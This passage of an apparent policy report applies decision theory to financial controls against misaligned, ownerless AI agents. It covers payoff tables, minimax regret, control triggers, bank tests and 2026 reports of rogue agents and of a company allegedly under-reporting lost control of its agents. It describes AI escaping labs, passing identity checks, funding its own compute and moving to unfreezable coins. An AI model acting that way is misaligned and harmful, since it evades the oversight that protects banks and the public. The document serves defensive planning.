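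The right cost to compare depends on who is paying. A government can subtract the $1.5 billion that fraud victims save from the $2 billion cost. A foundation that cares only about AI doesn't benefit from those savings, so it should ask what the whole $2 billion would achieve elsewhere. A bank regulator may be unable to spend its budget on laboratory security, so it would have fewer options to compare.

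### A payoff table

The next example compares four options across four scenarios. The payoffs are invented. Each is the net result, in points, of choosing an option if a given scenario happens. Doing nothing scores zero.

| Option | Fast takeoff inside a laboratory (25%) | Slow takeoff with ownerless agents (15%) | Lawful AI enrichment (15%) | Human crime only (45%) | Expected value | Largest regret |
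|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared controls | 1 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2.35 | 9 |
| Registration and caps | −1 | 12 | 4 | −1 | 1.70 | 11 |
| Ban on agent accounts | −8 | 14 | 6 | −8 | −2.60 | 18 |
| Laboratory security | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.95 | 11 |

The numbers are loosely based on the earlier estimates. Shared controls score 2 points against human criminals. They score no higher when an AI earns its money lawfully, because legal income triggers no alerts, and a fast takeoff gives them less time to achieve even that. The ban works best against ownerless agents but loses 8 points wherever it mainly blocks useful services. Laboratory security scores 3 points in the slow takeoff because it keeps some AIs from escaping.

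### Expected value

We find an expected value by multiplying each payoff by the probability of its scenario and adding the results. For laboratory security this is 0.25 × 10 + 0.15 × 3, or 2.95, the highest of the four.

Takeoff has never happened, so these probabilities can't be measured as frequencies. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954) gives the classic defense of using personal probabilities, which describe how a person would choose between acts with uncertain results. Someone who would rather win a prize if a slow takeoff happens than if a fair die lands on six gives slow takeoff more than a one-in-six chance, whether or not they like putting numbers on it.

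Savage also argues from consistency that a planner who ranks all the options in a single order and accepts the sure-thing principle is in practice already using probabilities, and that refusing to write them down only hides them. The sure-thing principle says that if you would prefer one act to another on learning that an event had happened, and also on learning that it hadn't, you should prefer it now.

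But he admits that people's judgments of probability can be vague. A planner who writes 15 percent for slow takeoff may not be able to say why it isn't 10 or 25, yet the expected values still come out to two decimal places. In this table, laboratory security leads shared controls by only 0.6 points.

### Minimax regret

Regret is how far an option falls short of the best available option in the same scenario. Savage called it "loss". Under the minimax regret rule, which uses no probabilities, a planner finds each option's largest regret across the scenarios and picks the option for which it is smallest.

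In a slow takeoff, for instance, the ban has a payoff of 14 and shared controls have a payoff of 6, so shared controls have a regret of 8. The largest regret for shared controls is 9, in the laboratory scenario. Every other option has a regret of at least 11 in at least one scenario, so shared controls are the best choice by this measure.

Regret is a better basis for a decision than the worst payoff alone, as Savage shows with the example of a ladder that may be defective. Replacing the ladder loses 1 unit, while using it gains 1 unit if it is sound and loses 10 if it isn't. A person who only wants to limit the worst payoff will replace the ladder no matter how many tests suggest it is sound, because using it could still turn out worse. If a regulator reasoned this way about AI agents, the results of a pilot program could never change the regulator's decision.

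His case for minimizing the largest regret is practical. When someone with inside information urges a different choice, the planner can answer that anyone who takes the cautious option can lose at most a modest, known amount, while the rival option has no such limit. The rule also suits committees. If four members are each certain of a different scenario, choosing the option with the smallest largest regret keeps the strongest objection from any member as mild as possible. But the rule ignores how many members hold each view, so one person with an extreme view can have as much influence as ten moderates.

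Savage thought the minimax regret rule was acceptable when the largest regret of the option it picks is small compared with what other serious options could lose in believable scenarios. The rule does badly by that test here, because the option it picks has a largest regret of 9, which is not much less than the 11 that another option could lose.

The more basic objection is that the minimax rule leaves out what people know. In the early 1950s, Savage imagined an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. A person following the rule would toss a coin to decide whether to take it, although Savage expected any reader to see that betting against obsolescence was a sound investment. In the payoff table, the rule gives the "human crime only" scenario no more weight than any of the speculative scenarios, even though human crime already exists. In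 a new preface written in 1971, Savage listed minimax rules among the ill-founded devices of statistics.

### What happens without laboratory security

Suppose the person choosing is the bank regulator, who can't fund laboratory security. Removing that option shouldn't affect how the other three compare, but under minimax regret it does.

| Option and choices available | Fast takeoff inside a laboratory | Slow takeoff with ownerless agents | Lawful AI enrichment | Human crime only | Largest regret |
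|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared controls, all four options | 9 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| Registration and caps, all four options | 11 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| Shared controls, no laboratory security | 0 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Registration and caps, no laboratory security | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Registration now has the smallest maximum regret, at 3, compared with 8 for shared controls and 10 for the ban, although its payoffs haven't changed. Laboratory security scored 10 points in the first scenario, so every financial control had a large regret there, and registration's was slightly larger than that of shared controls. Without laboratory security, the best score in that scenario is 1 point, so the slow takeoff decides the result instead. Registration is only 2 points behind the ban in the slow takeoff, while shared controls are 8 behind.

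Savage credits this objection to Herman Chernoff, another statistician, and illustrates it with a shopper who switches from chicken to duck on hearing that the butcher also has goose. He agrees that no rule with this property can be said to find the best act. But he replies that nobody sensible says this one does, and that it may still be a useful rule of thumb for people who can't settle on probabilities.

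Statisticians have looked for a rule without such flaws. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compared several criteria by the axioms they satisfy. Nordbrock (1974), in *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, listed eight properties that a good criterion should have and noted that no common criterion had all eight. Nordbrock's iterated version of minimax regret did, but only for decision problems that met certain further conditions.

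Expected value doesn't have this flaw. Without laboratory security, shared controls still rank first at 2.35 and registration second at 1.70.

A funder can also split the budget. Savage lets the planner choose between acts at random, and splitting a budget has the same arithmetic if payoffs are proportional to spending. Giving 45 percent to laboratory security and 55 percent to registration produces a largest regret of 6.05, compared with 9 for shared controls alone. Shared controls were the best choice when the funder could pick only one option, but the best mixture excludes them because they are mediocre in both of the scenarios where regrets are large, while the other two options are each strong in one.

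That result depends on payoffs being proportional to spending, which is doubtful for registration. Half a register may be worth much less than half as much as a complete one, because sellers will ignore it. The combination also has an expected value of about 2.26, below the 2.95 of laboratory security alone. Still, a funder who picks the single option with the lowest maximum regret, without checking combinations, may miss a combination that lowers it further.

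### Robust decision making

*Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) argues that seeking better predictions can be counterproductive, and sometimes dangerous, when the world is changing fast. Lempert's method uses computers to test strategies against a very large number of plausible futures. Analysts propose a strategy, find the futures in which it performs badly, and work out what those futures have in common. They then use the result to improve the strategy or to decide whether they can accept the weakness.

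We can do a small version of this by hand. Let q be the probability of the slow takeoff, and scale the other three probabilities so that they keep their proportions. In the slow takeoff, registration beats shared controls by 6 points. Averaged over the other scenarios, it trails them by 1.82 points. Registration is therefore ahead when

6q > 1.82 × (1 − q)

which happens when q is above about 23 percent. A planner choosing between these two controls doesn't need to know whether 15 percent is correct, only whether the true figure is above or below 23.

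Laboratory security is still in front at that point. With all four options available, the same method gives these results:

| Change to the probabilities | Option with the highest expected value |
|---|---|
| Fast takeoff inside a laboratory falls below about 20% | Shared controls |
| No change | Laboratory security |
| Slow takeoff with ownerless agents rises above about 25% | Registration and caps |
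| Slow takeoff with ownerless agents rises above about 73% | Ban on agent accounts |

A different option comes out best if one probability falls by just over five percentage points or another rises by just over ten. Nobody can forecast takeoff that precisely, so the first three options are all defensible. The ban is defensible only for someone who is nearly three-quarters certain of one scenario. This comparison is useful even though the table's numbers are invented, and a planner with better numbers could learn more by varying the payoffs as well as the probabilities.

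The method lets people who disagree about probabilities work from the same table, and it replaces the question "how likely is this?" with the easier one "is it more likely than that?" Planners still have to judge which futures to include and what counts as performing well enough. Leaving out the laboratory scenario, for example, would make laboratory security look pointless. Shared controls are the only option that passes a standard of at least 1 point in every scenario, but the only one that fails a standard of at least 10 points in at least one dangerous scenario. A planner can easily set the standard after seeing which option it favors.

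For most planners, then, expected value with this kind of test is a better basis for choosing than minimax regret. Regret is still useful as a check. For example, laboratory security has the highest expected value, but its regret of 11 in the slow takeoff is a sign that it provides almost no protection in that scenario.

### Value of information

Sometimes the best choice is to learn more before deciding. The value of information is the gain in expected payoff from deciding after learning something instead of before.

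Savage gives an example with three coins. Either two are pennies and one is a dime, or two are dimes and one is a penny. A person must guess the denomination of the odd coin and pays 8 if wrong. Guessing by tossing a fair coin gives an expected loss of 4. For a fee of 1, the person may look at one of the three coins before guessing. The best plan is to choose that coin at random and guess that the odd coin is the other denomination, which is wrong one time in three. The expected loss is then 1 plus a third of 8, or about 3.67, so looking is worth slightly more than the fee.

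In the payoff table, a planner who knew which scenario was coming could choose the best option for it, giving an expected payoff of 6.4 points. Without that knowledge, the best option has an expected payoff of 2.95 points. Perfect information isn't available, but it would add 3.45 points, which is more than the expected payoff of any option.

A more realistic study of whether a slow takeoff with ownerless agents is coming might give the right answer 80 percent of the time in either case. If the answer is yes, the probability rises from 15 to 41 percent and the planner switches to registration. If it is no, the probability falls to 4 percent and the planner keeps laboratory security. The study is worth about 0.56 points. A study that could only move the probability to somewhere between 10 and 20 percent would be worth nothing in this table, because laboratory security would remain the best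 choice.

Information about e may be easier to get. Suppose the control again has a net cost of $0.5 billion, p is still 5 percent, and e is equally likely to be 5 percent or 0.05 percent. The control then gains $4.5 billion if e is high and loses $450 million if it is low. It gains about $2 billion on average, so the planner should fund it even without knowing which value is right. A test that settled the question would let the planner avoid the $450 million loss half the time, so it is worth $225 million. Letting a trusted team test a supervised AI against real bank checks would presumably cost a small fraction of that, although one test is unlikely to settle e completely.

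Calculating the value of information also requires probabilities, so vague probabilities are a problem here just as they are for expected value. Research can also delay protection. If a control takes two years to build, studying it for two years first moves protection from year two to year four, unless some of the building can start during the study.

### Betting on the scenario where the work matters

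Some people who work on AI risk would object to robustness. They would argue that performing tolerably in a scenario has no value if nothing done about payments can change its outcome. On this view, a payments expert should assume a slow takeoff with ownerless agents, where payment controls could change the outcome, and build whatever works best in that scenario.

The premise is correct, and expected value already accounts for it. A scenario in which every option has the same payoff doesn't affect the ranking. Each scenario contributes to the comparison between two options the gap between their payoffs multiplied by the scenario's probability. The gaps for registration and shared controls are as follows.

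| Scenario | Probability | Registration's lead, in points | Probability × lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff inside a laboratory | 25% | −2 | −0.50 |
| Slow takeoff with ownerless agents | 15% | +6 | +0.90 |
| Lawful AI enrichment | 15% | +2 | +0.30 |
| Human crime only | 45% | −3 | −1.35 |
| Total | | | −0.65 |

The slow-takeoff scenario has the largest gap, but the human-crime-only scenario is three times as likely and outweighs it. An expert who considered only the slow takeoff would choose the ban rather than registration. The ban earns 14 points in that scenario but loses 8 in scenarios with a combined probability of 70 percent.

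Concentrating is more reasonable for one funder among many. If governments and banks already pay for broad protection, a small foundation that also spreads its money adds a little to everything, while a specialist might do something that nobody else would. Concentrating is also more reasonable when a failed bet would lose little. Registration loses 1 point in its bad scenarios, which is a tolerable loss.

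People may come to believe a scenario is likely because their work would matter most in it. If a payments expert lets their probability of a slow takeoff rise from 15 to 30 percent for this reason, registration scores 3.5 points to laboratory security's 3.0, and the expert would sincerely report that payments work scores higher.

### Suspicious convergence

A bank's head of fraud prevention might learn about misaligned AI and conclude that the best defense against it is more fraud prevention. Lewis's *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* describes the same pattern in a man who believes that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When his friend says that she mainly cares about human welfare, he decides that donating to the opera is best for that too.

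Lewis allows that options that do well by one measure often do fairly well by another, just as fast runners tend to be good throwers. But the fastest runner is seldom the best thrower, partly because training for one takes time from the other, and partly because some of the many other good runners will happen to throw better. It is less surprising for the same option to be best by both measures when there are few options or the measures are very closely related.

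Shared controls fit this description well. In the payoff table they are the best option when the only problem is human crime, but third of four in the slow takeoff. It is believable that they are good for both problems, but the claim that they are best for both would need its own evidence. Lewis points out that the suspicion doesn't prove anybody wrong, since a biased person can still have a sound argument. But it gives a funder a reason to discount the conclusion when it comes from people who sell or run AML systems, and to look directly for the best control against AI.

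A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *convergence thesis between longtermism and neartermism*, offers many weak arguments that it would not be surprising if the best actions were the same for people who give great weight to the far future and people who don't. It does not claim that they are the same. The general point seems fair. Two aims can share a bottleneck, and in payments they may, because a criminal and an ownerless AI could both need an account in a false name.

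If AI is really the reason for spending more on shared controls, it should change which ones are chosen. A fraud department will give priority to whatever reduces this year's losses. The estimates for an AI were highest for pressure on sellers of computing power and for freezing accounts quickly after a report, and lowest for general AML monitoring. Someone who learns about the AI problem and still recommends the same monitoring software as last year probably hasn't considered AI when choosing controls.

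### Controls that would get funding anyway

Another objection to spending public or charitable money on shared controls is that much of the spending would happen anyway. The worked value of B for better detection of fake identities therefore includes only a third of the lasting benefit. The same discount applies to the benefit against misaligned AI, because a check that a bank would have bought without help would have stopped the AI too.

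Counting only the additional benefit can change the table's values substantially. Suppose each payoff for shared controls already subtracts 1 point of cost, so their expected benefit before costs is 3.35. If the funder pays the full cost but only a third of the benefit is additional, the expected value falls from 2.35 to about 0.12. Shared controls stay ahead of registration only if more than about 81 percent of their benefit is additional. The benefit of registration should be discounted similarly if payment companies and banks would build agent registries for their own reasons.

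A well-designed subsidy can avoid part of this problem by paying only banks that wouldn't otherwise buy the control, but those banks are hard to identify, and every bank has a reason to claim it is one. It is probably easier to fund measures that no single firm has much reason to buy. A bank that shares its records of rejected applications mainly protects other banks. A stablecoin issuer that staffs a desk to answer urgent reports from AI developers earns nothing from it. A small cloud company that checks its customers may lose them to a competitor that doesn't. All three measures get little commercial funding, and two of them are in the areas where the estimates of e against an AI were highest.

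## Decide what to build now, what to prepare and when to change course

Some controls are worth running before anyone has found an ownerless agent, because they help against human criminals or cost very little. Running others now would burden honest users for years if nothing happened, but building them after a warning would take too long. A planner with a budget for financial controls can sort them into three lists.

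| List | Measure | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | Desks at stablecoin issuers and exchanges that answer urgent reports from AI developers and cloud companies | Takes months, also helps fraud victims, and firms can lift a mistaken freeze |
| Build now | Customer checks at large cloud companies | Reaches an AI that pays in bitcoin or earns its money lawfully |
| Build now | Shared records of rejected account applications | Mainly protects other banks, so no single bank has much reason to pay |
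| Build now | Tests of existing controls and baseline measurements | Nobody can tell whether a threshold has been crossed without them |
| Prepare, leave off | A technical standard and small pilot for registering agents | Slow to build, and mostly a burden on honest users until needed |
| Prepare, leave off | A draft law requiring every seller of computing power to check customers | Would take years across the industry |
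| Prepare, leave off | An emergency power to cut off agents, with a narrow trigger and quick court review | Dangerous to use casually, but hard to design in a crisis |
| Do not build | A ban on accounts for AI agents | Does more harm than good in most scenarios |
| Do not build | Identity checks on every stablecoin holder | Very costly, and US agencies consider them unfeasible |
| Do not build | Human approval of every purchase above about $50 | Owners would soon approve requests without reading them |

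The shared record of rejected applications is the most debatable entry on the first list. If one bank wrongly rejects an honest applicant, every other bank may see the rejection, so applicants need a way to see and correct their records.

Experience with cryptocurrency bans is a reason to keep the ban on the last list. In FATF's survey (2026), 33 of 144 jurisdictions fully or partly prohibited cryptocurrency businesses. Assessors have rated only six of the 33 largely compliant with FATF's standard, and 16 lower. A country still has to find the businesses that ignore its ban, and banks would have the same trouble finding AI agents that pose as people.

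### When waiting stops being useful

Waiting is valuable because a planner may learn that a control is unnecessary and never pay for it. But waiting only works if the planner can build the control within the warning period, which runs from the first convincing evidence of a threat to the moment when the control can no longer change the outcome.

The table shows how many months of protection a control would provide during that period. The control takes one month to switch on if it has been prepared, and 24 months to build if nobody has started it.

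| Length of warning | Already running | Built but switched off | Not yet started |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 months | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| 24 months | 24 | 23 | 0 |
| 36 months | 36 | 35 | 12 |

Suppose this control costs $40 million to build over two years, and then either $30 million a year to run or $4 million a year to keep ready but switched off. If no threat appears within five years of the start of construction, building and running it costs $130 million, while building it and keeping it ready costs $52 million. The planner who keeps it switched off saves $78 million but loses one month of protection.

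Preparing a control in advance makes less sense if it takes only weeks to build. A bank that can block agents at login within weeks, as several did in October 2026, can reasonably wait to build that control.

Warning times may be shorter than they look, because investigators need time to notice and confirm a threat. In the growth model, an AI whose money grows by 50 percent a month takes 17 months to multiply it a thousandfold. If investigators confirm the case four months after the growth begins, 13 months remain. For an AI that doubles its money every month, only six months remain. Neither is likely to be enough time to set up a mandatory register of agents.

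### Seven years of the Travel Rule

FATF's Travel Rule shows how slowly an international payment rule can take effect. When a customer sends cryptocurrency through an exchange, the exchange must collect and keep details of the sender and recipient, and pass them securely to the firm receiving the transfer. FATF already had a similar rule for bank transfers when it adopted this one in June 2019, but each country then had to write it into national law.

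| Survey year | Jurisdictions with a Travel Rule law | Share of those that answered |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 35 of 90 | 39 percent |
| 2024 | 65 of 94 | 69 percent |
| 2025 | 85 of 117 | 73 percent |
| 2026 | 91 of 109 | 83 percent |

In 2026, 91 jurisdictions had a law and another 11 were working on one. Of the 91, 55 had not yet issued any findings or taken any supervisory or enforcement action under their law. After seven years, 36 jurisdictions, or about a third of those that answered, had both a law and some record of supervising it.

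These figures may be too favorable, because governments reported on themselves and 58 of the 205 jurisdictions in FATF's network did not reply to the wider survey. By April 2026, FATF's assessors had found that only 43 of 149 jurisdictions met or mostly met the requirement for preventive measures, which covers the Travel Rule among other duties. Some of those assessments may be out of date.

The counts also give small and large markets the same weight. In its announcement of the update, FATF (2026) estimates that about 97 percent of the global market is in jurisdictions it classes as materially important, so progress there matters far more than the total count.

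A control would probably take less than seven years if only a few companies had to agree on it, or if it were a response to an emergency. In 2022, Canada let banks freeze protesters' accounts within days. A register of agents would be more like the Travel Rule, because firms in many countries would have to exchange the same information about a payer and trust it. The technical standard and the agreement on who checks what take a long time to produce but cost little to maintain, so it makes sense to finish them first.

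### Triggers for switching controls on

A trigger should specify the evidence, the threshold, who confirms that the threshold has been met and what happens next. If nobody has settled who confirms it and what follows, officials may still be arguing about the evidence when the warning time runs out. The thresholds here are starting points, since nobody has the data to set them precisely.

| Evidence | Sample threshold | Who confirms it | What happens next |
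|---|---|---|---|
| An ownerless agent pays its own costs | Its income covers its computing bills for 30 days in a row, and nobody controls it | Two independent investigators with access to payment and server records | The reporting desks work around the clock, and lawmakers take up the duty on all sellers of computing power |
| An AI passes live identity checks at scale | It succeeds in at least 5 percent of 400 applications, in an authorized test at four or more banks | The test team and the banks' supervisor | Banks add a second, independent check for new accounts |
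| More payments have no identifiable owner | Their share of sampled payments to sellers of computing power doubles within a year and exceeds 2 percent | A financial regulator | Investigators trace the payments. If ownerless agents made at least a tenth of them, registration begins |

The first threshold requires income because an agent that starts with $10,000 could pay rent for a month without earning anything. One self-supporting agent would justify the cheap, reversible steps in the table, but a government should use the emergency power only if investigators find that many agents running on the same model are out of control.

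For the second trigger, a success rate of 5 percent in 400 attempts would be fairly strong evidence, because the true rate would probably be between 3 and 8 percent. At a 5 percent success rate, an AI that applied to 14 banks would have a better than even chance of getting at least one account, if the banks decided independently.

The third trigger can't work yet because there is no reliable baseline. FATF tried to measure transfers between self-hosted wallets, but data from different companies varied too much for it to give definitive figures. Only 31 of 133 jurisdictions collect and assess such data. A regulator could start with a smaller task, such as tracing a random sample of payments to large cloud companies every quarter. The share might rise because honest customers want privacy, so this trigger first starts an investigation.

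### Triggers for scaling back

Older anti-money-laundering duties have tended to stay in force, so a new control needs rules for ending it as well. For example:

- The emergency power lapses after two years unless lawmakers renew it.
- A funder stops paying for a control if even an optimistic reading of the tests puts e, the fraction of harm averted, below its break-even value at two annual reviews in a row.
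- A bank suspends automatic restrictions if it restricts more than 1,000 honest accounts for each harmful agent it confirms.
- Regulators loosen a control if c, the share of an AI's spending that crosses a controllable point, falls by more than a fifth because agents have moved to other ways of paying.
- Funders move their money to other defenses if tests and incidents show that AIs can reliably get computing power without paying for it.

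A long period without any confirmed ownerless agents is also a reason to scale back, but only if somebody has done a search that would probably have found them. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 20 percent chance that such agents exist. If a search that would find them 80 percent of the time finds nothing, the probability falls to about 5 percent. If the search would find them only 10 percent of the time, the probability falls only to about 18 percent.

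### Arizona's investigation

On November 18, 2026, Arizona Attorney General Kris Mayes said her office had opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other AI companies over the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents". She declined to name the other companies, according to a Reuters story carried by Claims Journal, *Arizona Investigating OpenAI, Others Over Possible Rogue Agents* (2026). Her office had contacted Arizona banks, but she would not name them or say how they responded.

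The investigation is confirmed, and so are the logins to bank accounts by customers' own agents. The infiltration is still an allegation. Mayes's office is investigating possible ongoing violations of state law, and it may never bring charges.

Infobae's *Arizona abrió una investigación penal contra OpenAI por agentes de IA* (2026) points out that the public information doesn't describe what the agents did inside the banks or mention any affected customers. Recent bank outages had added to fears of attacks by agents, but nobody had disclosed such an attack, and the October reports hadn't confirmed any customer losses.

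Part of the difficulty is that "rogue" can describe different kinds of agents. Jake Williams, a security analyst quoted by Scripps News, uses it for an agent that pursues its assigned task in a way its developer or user did not anticipate. By that definition, an assistant that phones a bank without asking its owner is rogue, even if its owner is known. Mayes could be describing agents like that, agents that escaped from a company's tests, or agents with no owner. The October reports make the first the most likely, but she may have evidence she hasn't published.

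Nothing public so far meets any of the three triggers. The first requires payment and server records showing that an agent covered its own computing bills for 30 days, plus good evidence that no person controlled it. An agent that logs in with a customer's password doesn't count toward the second, because the customer passed the identity check. A finding that agents had opened accounts in invented names would be a strong reason to run the authorized test immediately. The third trigger requires a random sample, because cases chosen by prosecutors can't show that a share is rising.

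A conviction might not meet a trigger either, because a company could break state law through agents whose owners are known. For now, a sensible and inexpensive response is for regulators to ask banks to preserve their login records, and to ask Mayes's office who controlled the agents, where any money came from and who paid for the computing.

### The attorneys general's warning and what followed

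Arizona also signed a broader warning in September. *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026) announced the letter, in which 26 attorneys general urged Congress to regulate AI immediately. They wrote that recent incidents showed a potential threat to the financial system, critical infrastructure and national security. The announcement cites the attack on Hugging Face and later admissions by Anthropic and Meta about their own agents, but no attacks on banks.

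The attorneys general asked for federal oversight of safety testing, government-led incident responses with public findings, and safety decisions free from commercial pressure. They also wanted international cooperation on the pace of AI and opposed any federal law that would override state rules. None of these requests is for a payment control, but public findings would make the triggers much easier to use.

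California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on November 16, illustrates why. According to Infobae, California says in the complaint that OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during tests, but had publicly reported only 27 incidents. If both figures count the same kind of event, anyone relying on public disclosures would have missed about two-thirds of them. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the suit also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations. An OpenAI spokesman said the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem that every major laboratory had identified.

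Federal policy has moved more slowly. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, contrasts the letter with the federal banking agencies' guidance, which had left out agentic AI throughout the year. The OCC's November framework has since covered AI agents that banks use themselves. After the October reports, Senator Mark Warner called on Congress to pass his AI AGENT Act, which Common Dreams' *'Pause AI Now!' Sanders Says as US Banks Let Agents Operate* describes as federal rules for agents that act on people's behalf.

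Senator Ruben Gallego later asked a Treasury nominee what should happen if agents searching for risk suddenly caused a run on banks. She called for balancing benefits to consumers against the safety of the banking system, and promised to coordinate with other regulators under existing law, FedScoop reports.

This political attention may shorten the time it takes to pass a new rule, but it doesn't make an ownerless agent more likely to exist.

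### How to test a control

An authorized trial is the most direct way to measure e. A bank agrees to let a supervised AI apply for accounts. Its regulator and only a few employees know about the trial, so that the other employees behave normally. The accounts hold little money, and a person can stop the AI at any time. Human testers should make the same number of attempts, because the difference between the two success rates shows how much the AI changes the problem.

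The team should publish success rates but not methods. Even if 300 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1 percent. The team should also report how long the bank takes to close any account it fails to block, since an account that lasts two days is much less useful to an AI than one that lasts a year.

Some cooperation of this kind already exists. According to RMF24's Polish summary of Axios reporting, the largest banks took part in tests of Anthropic's Mythos model to learn about attack methods and prepare defenses.

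A bank can test its monitoring by planting transactions. A small team moves the bank's own money in patterns that resemble an ownerless agent's, then counts how many of the payments the bank detects and how quickly it acts. If the team plants 200 payments, and staff flag 60 and freeze 24 within a day, the control stops 12 percent of them. Most of the failures are payments that staff never flagged, so better detection would help more than a faster freeze. The test probably overstates how well the control works, because the testers can only plant patterns they have thought of.

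The effect on human criminals is easier to measure, by comparing firms that adopt a control at different times. Researchers record how fraud changes at the early adopters and subtract the change at firms that haven't adopted it yet. Ideally, a lottery decides which firms go first, because firms that volunteer may already be better at catching fraud.

This comparison can mislead if criminals move from early adopters to late ones. Suppose the two groups are the same size and each starts with 50 fraudulent accounts per 100,000. After the early group adopts, its rate falls to 30 and the late group's rises to 55. The comparison gives a reduction of 25, but the average across both groups has fallen by only 7.5. Researchers should therefore report the industry total as well.

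This method gives an estimate of B, the benefit against human criminals, and helps estimate C, the cost. It can't give an estimate of e while there are few or no ownerless agents to count.

### Signs that a control is failing

A common sign of failure is that reports rise while interceptions don't. FATF's surveys of countries that license cryptocurrency businesses contain a mild example. The share that had inspected such businesses rose from 73 percent in 2025 to 81 percent in 2026, while the share that had taken enforcement or administrative action fell from 73 to 71 percent. The difference is too small to prove anything, and better compliance could explain it. But if a bank's reports about suspected agents doubled and the amount of money it froze didn't increase, its supervisor should find out whether anyone was reading the reports.

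Defenses may also push activity elsewhere. FATF describes a financial conglomerate in Cambodia that laundered at least $4 billion between 2021 and early 2025. After a stablecoin issuer froze more than $29 million in a wallet linked to it, the conglomerate launched its own dollar stablecoin and advertised it as impossible to freeze. A count of frozen dollars would have shown only a success. A regulator can look for this kind of shift by asking sellers of computing power each quarter how customers paid, and checking whether payments have moved to coins that nobody can freeze.

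Registration is failing if only honest agents enroll. Decentralized finance, where programs provide financial services without a conventional company in the middle, shows that rules can apply to a sector yet lead to little registration. In FATF's survey, 44 of 142 jurisdictions said their measures applied to it, but only four required any of these services to be licensed or registered, and two had licensed or registered one.

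The share of agents involved in confirmed harm that were registered beforehand is therefore a better measure of success than the total number of registered agents. If 90 percent of all known agents were registered but only 5 percent of the harmful ones were, a regulator should not claim that the register controls ownerless agents.
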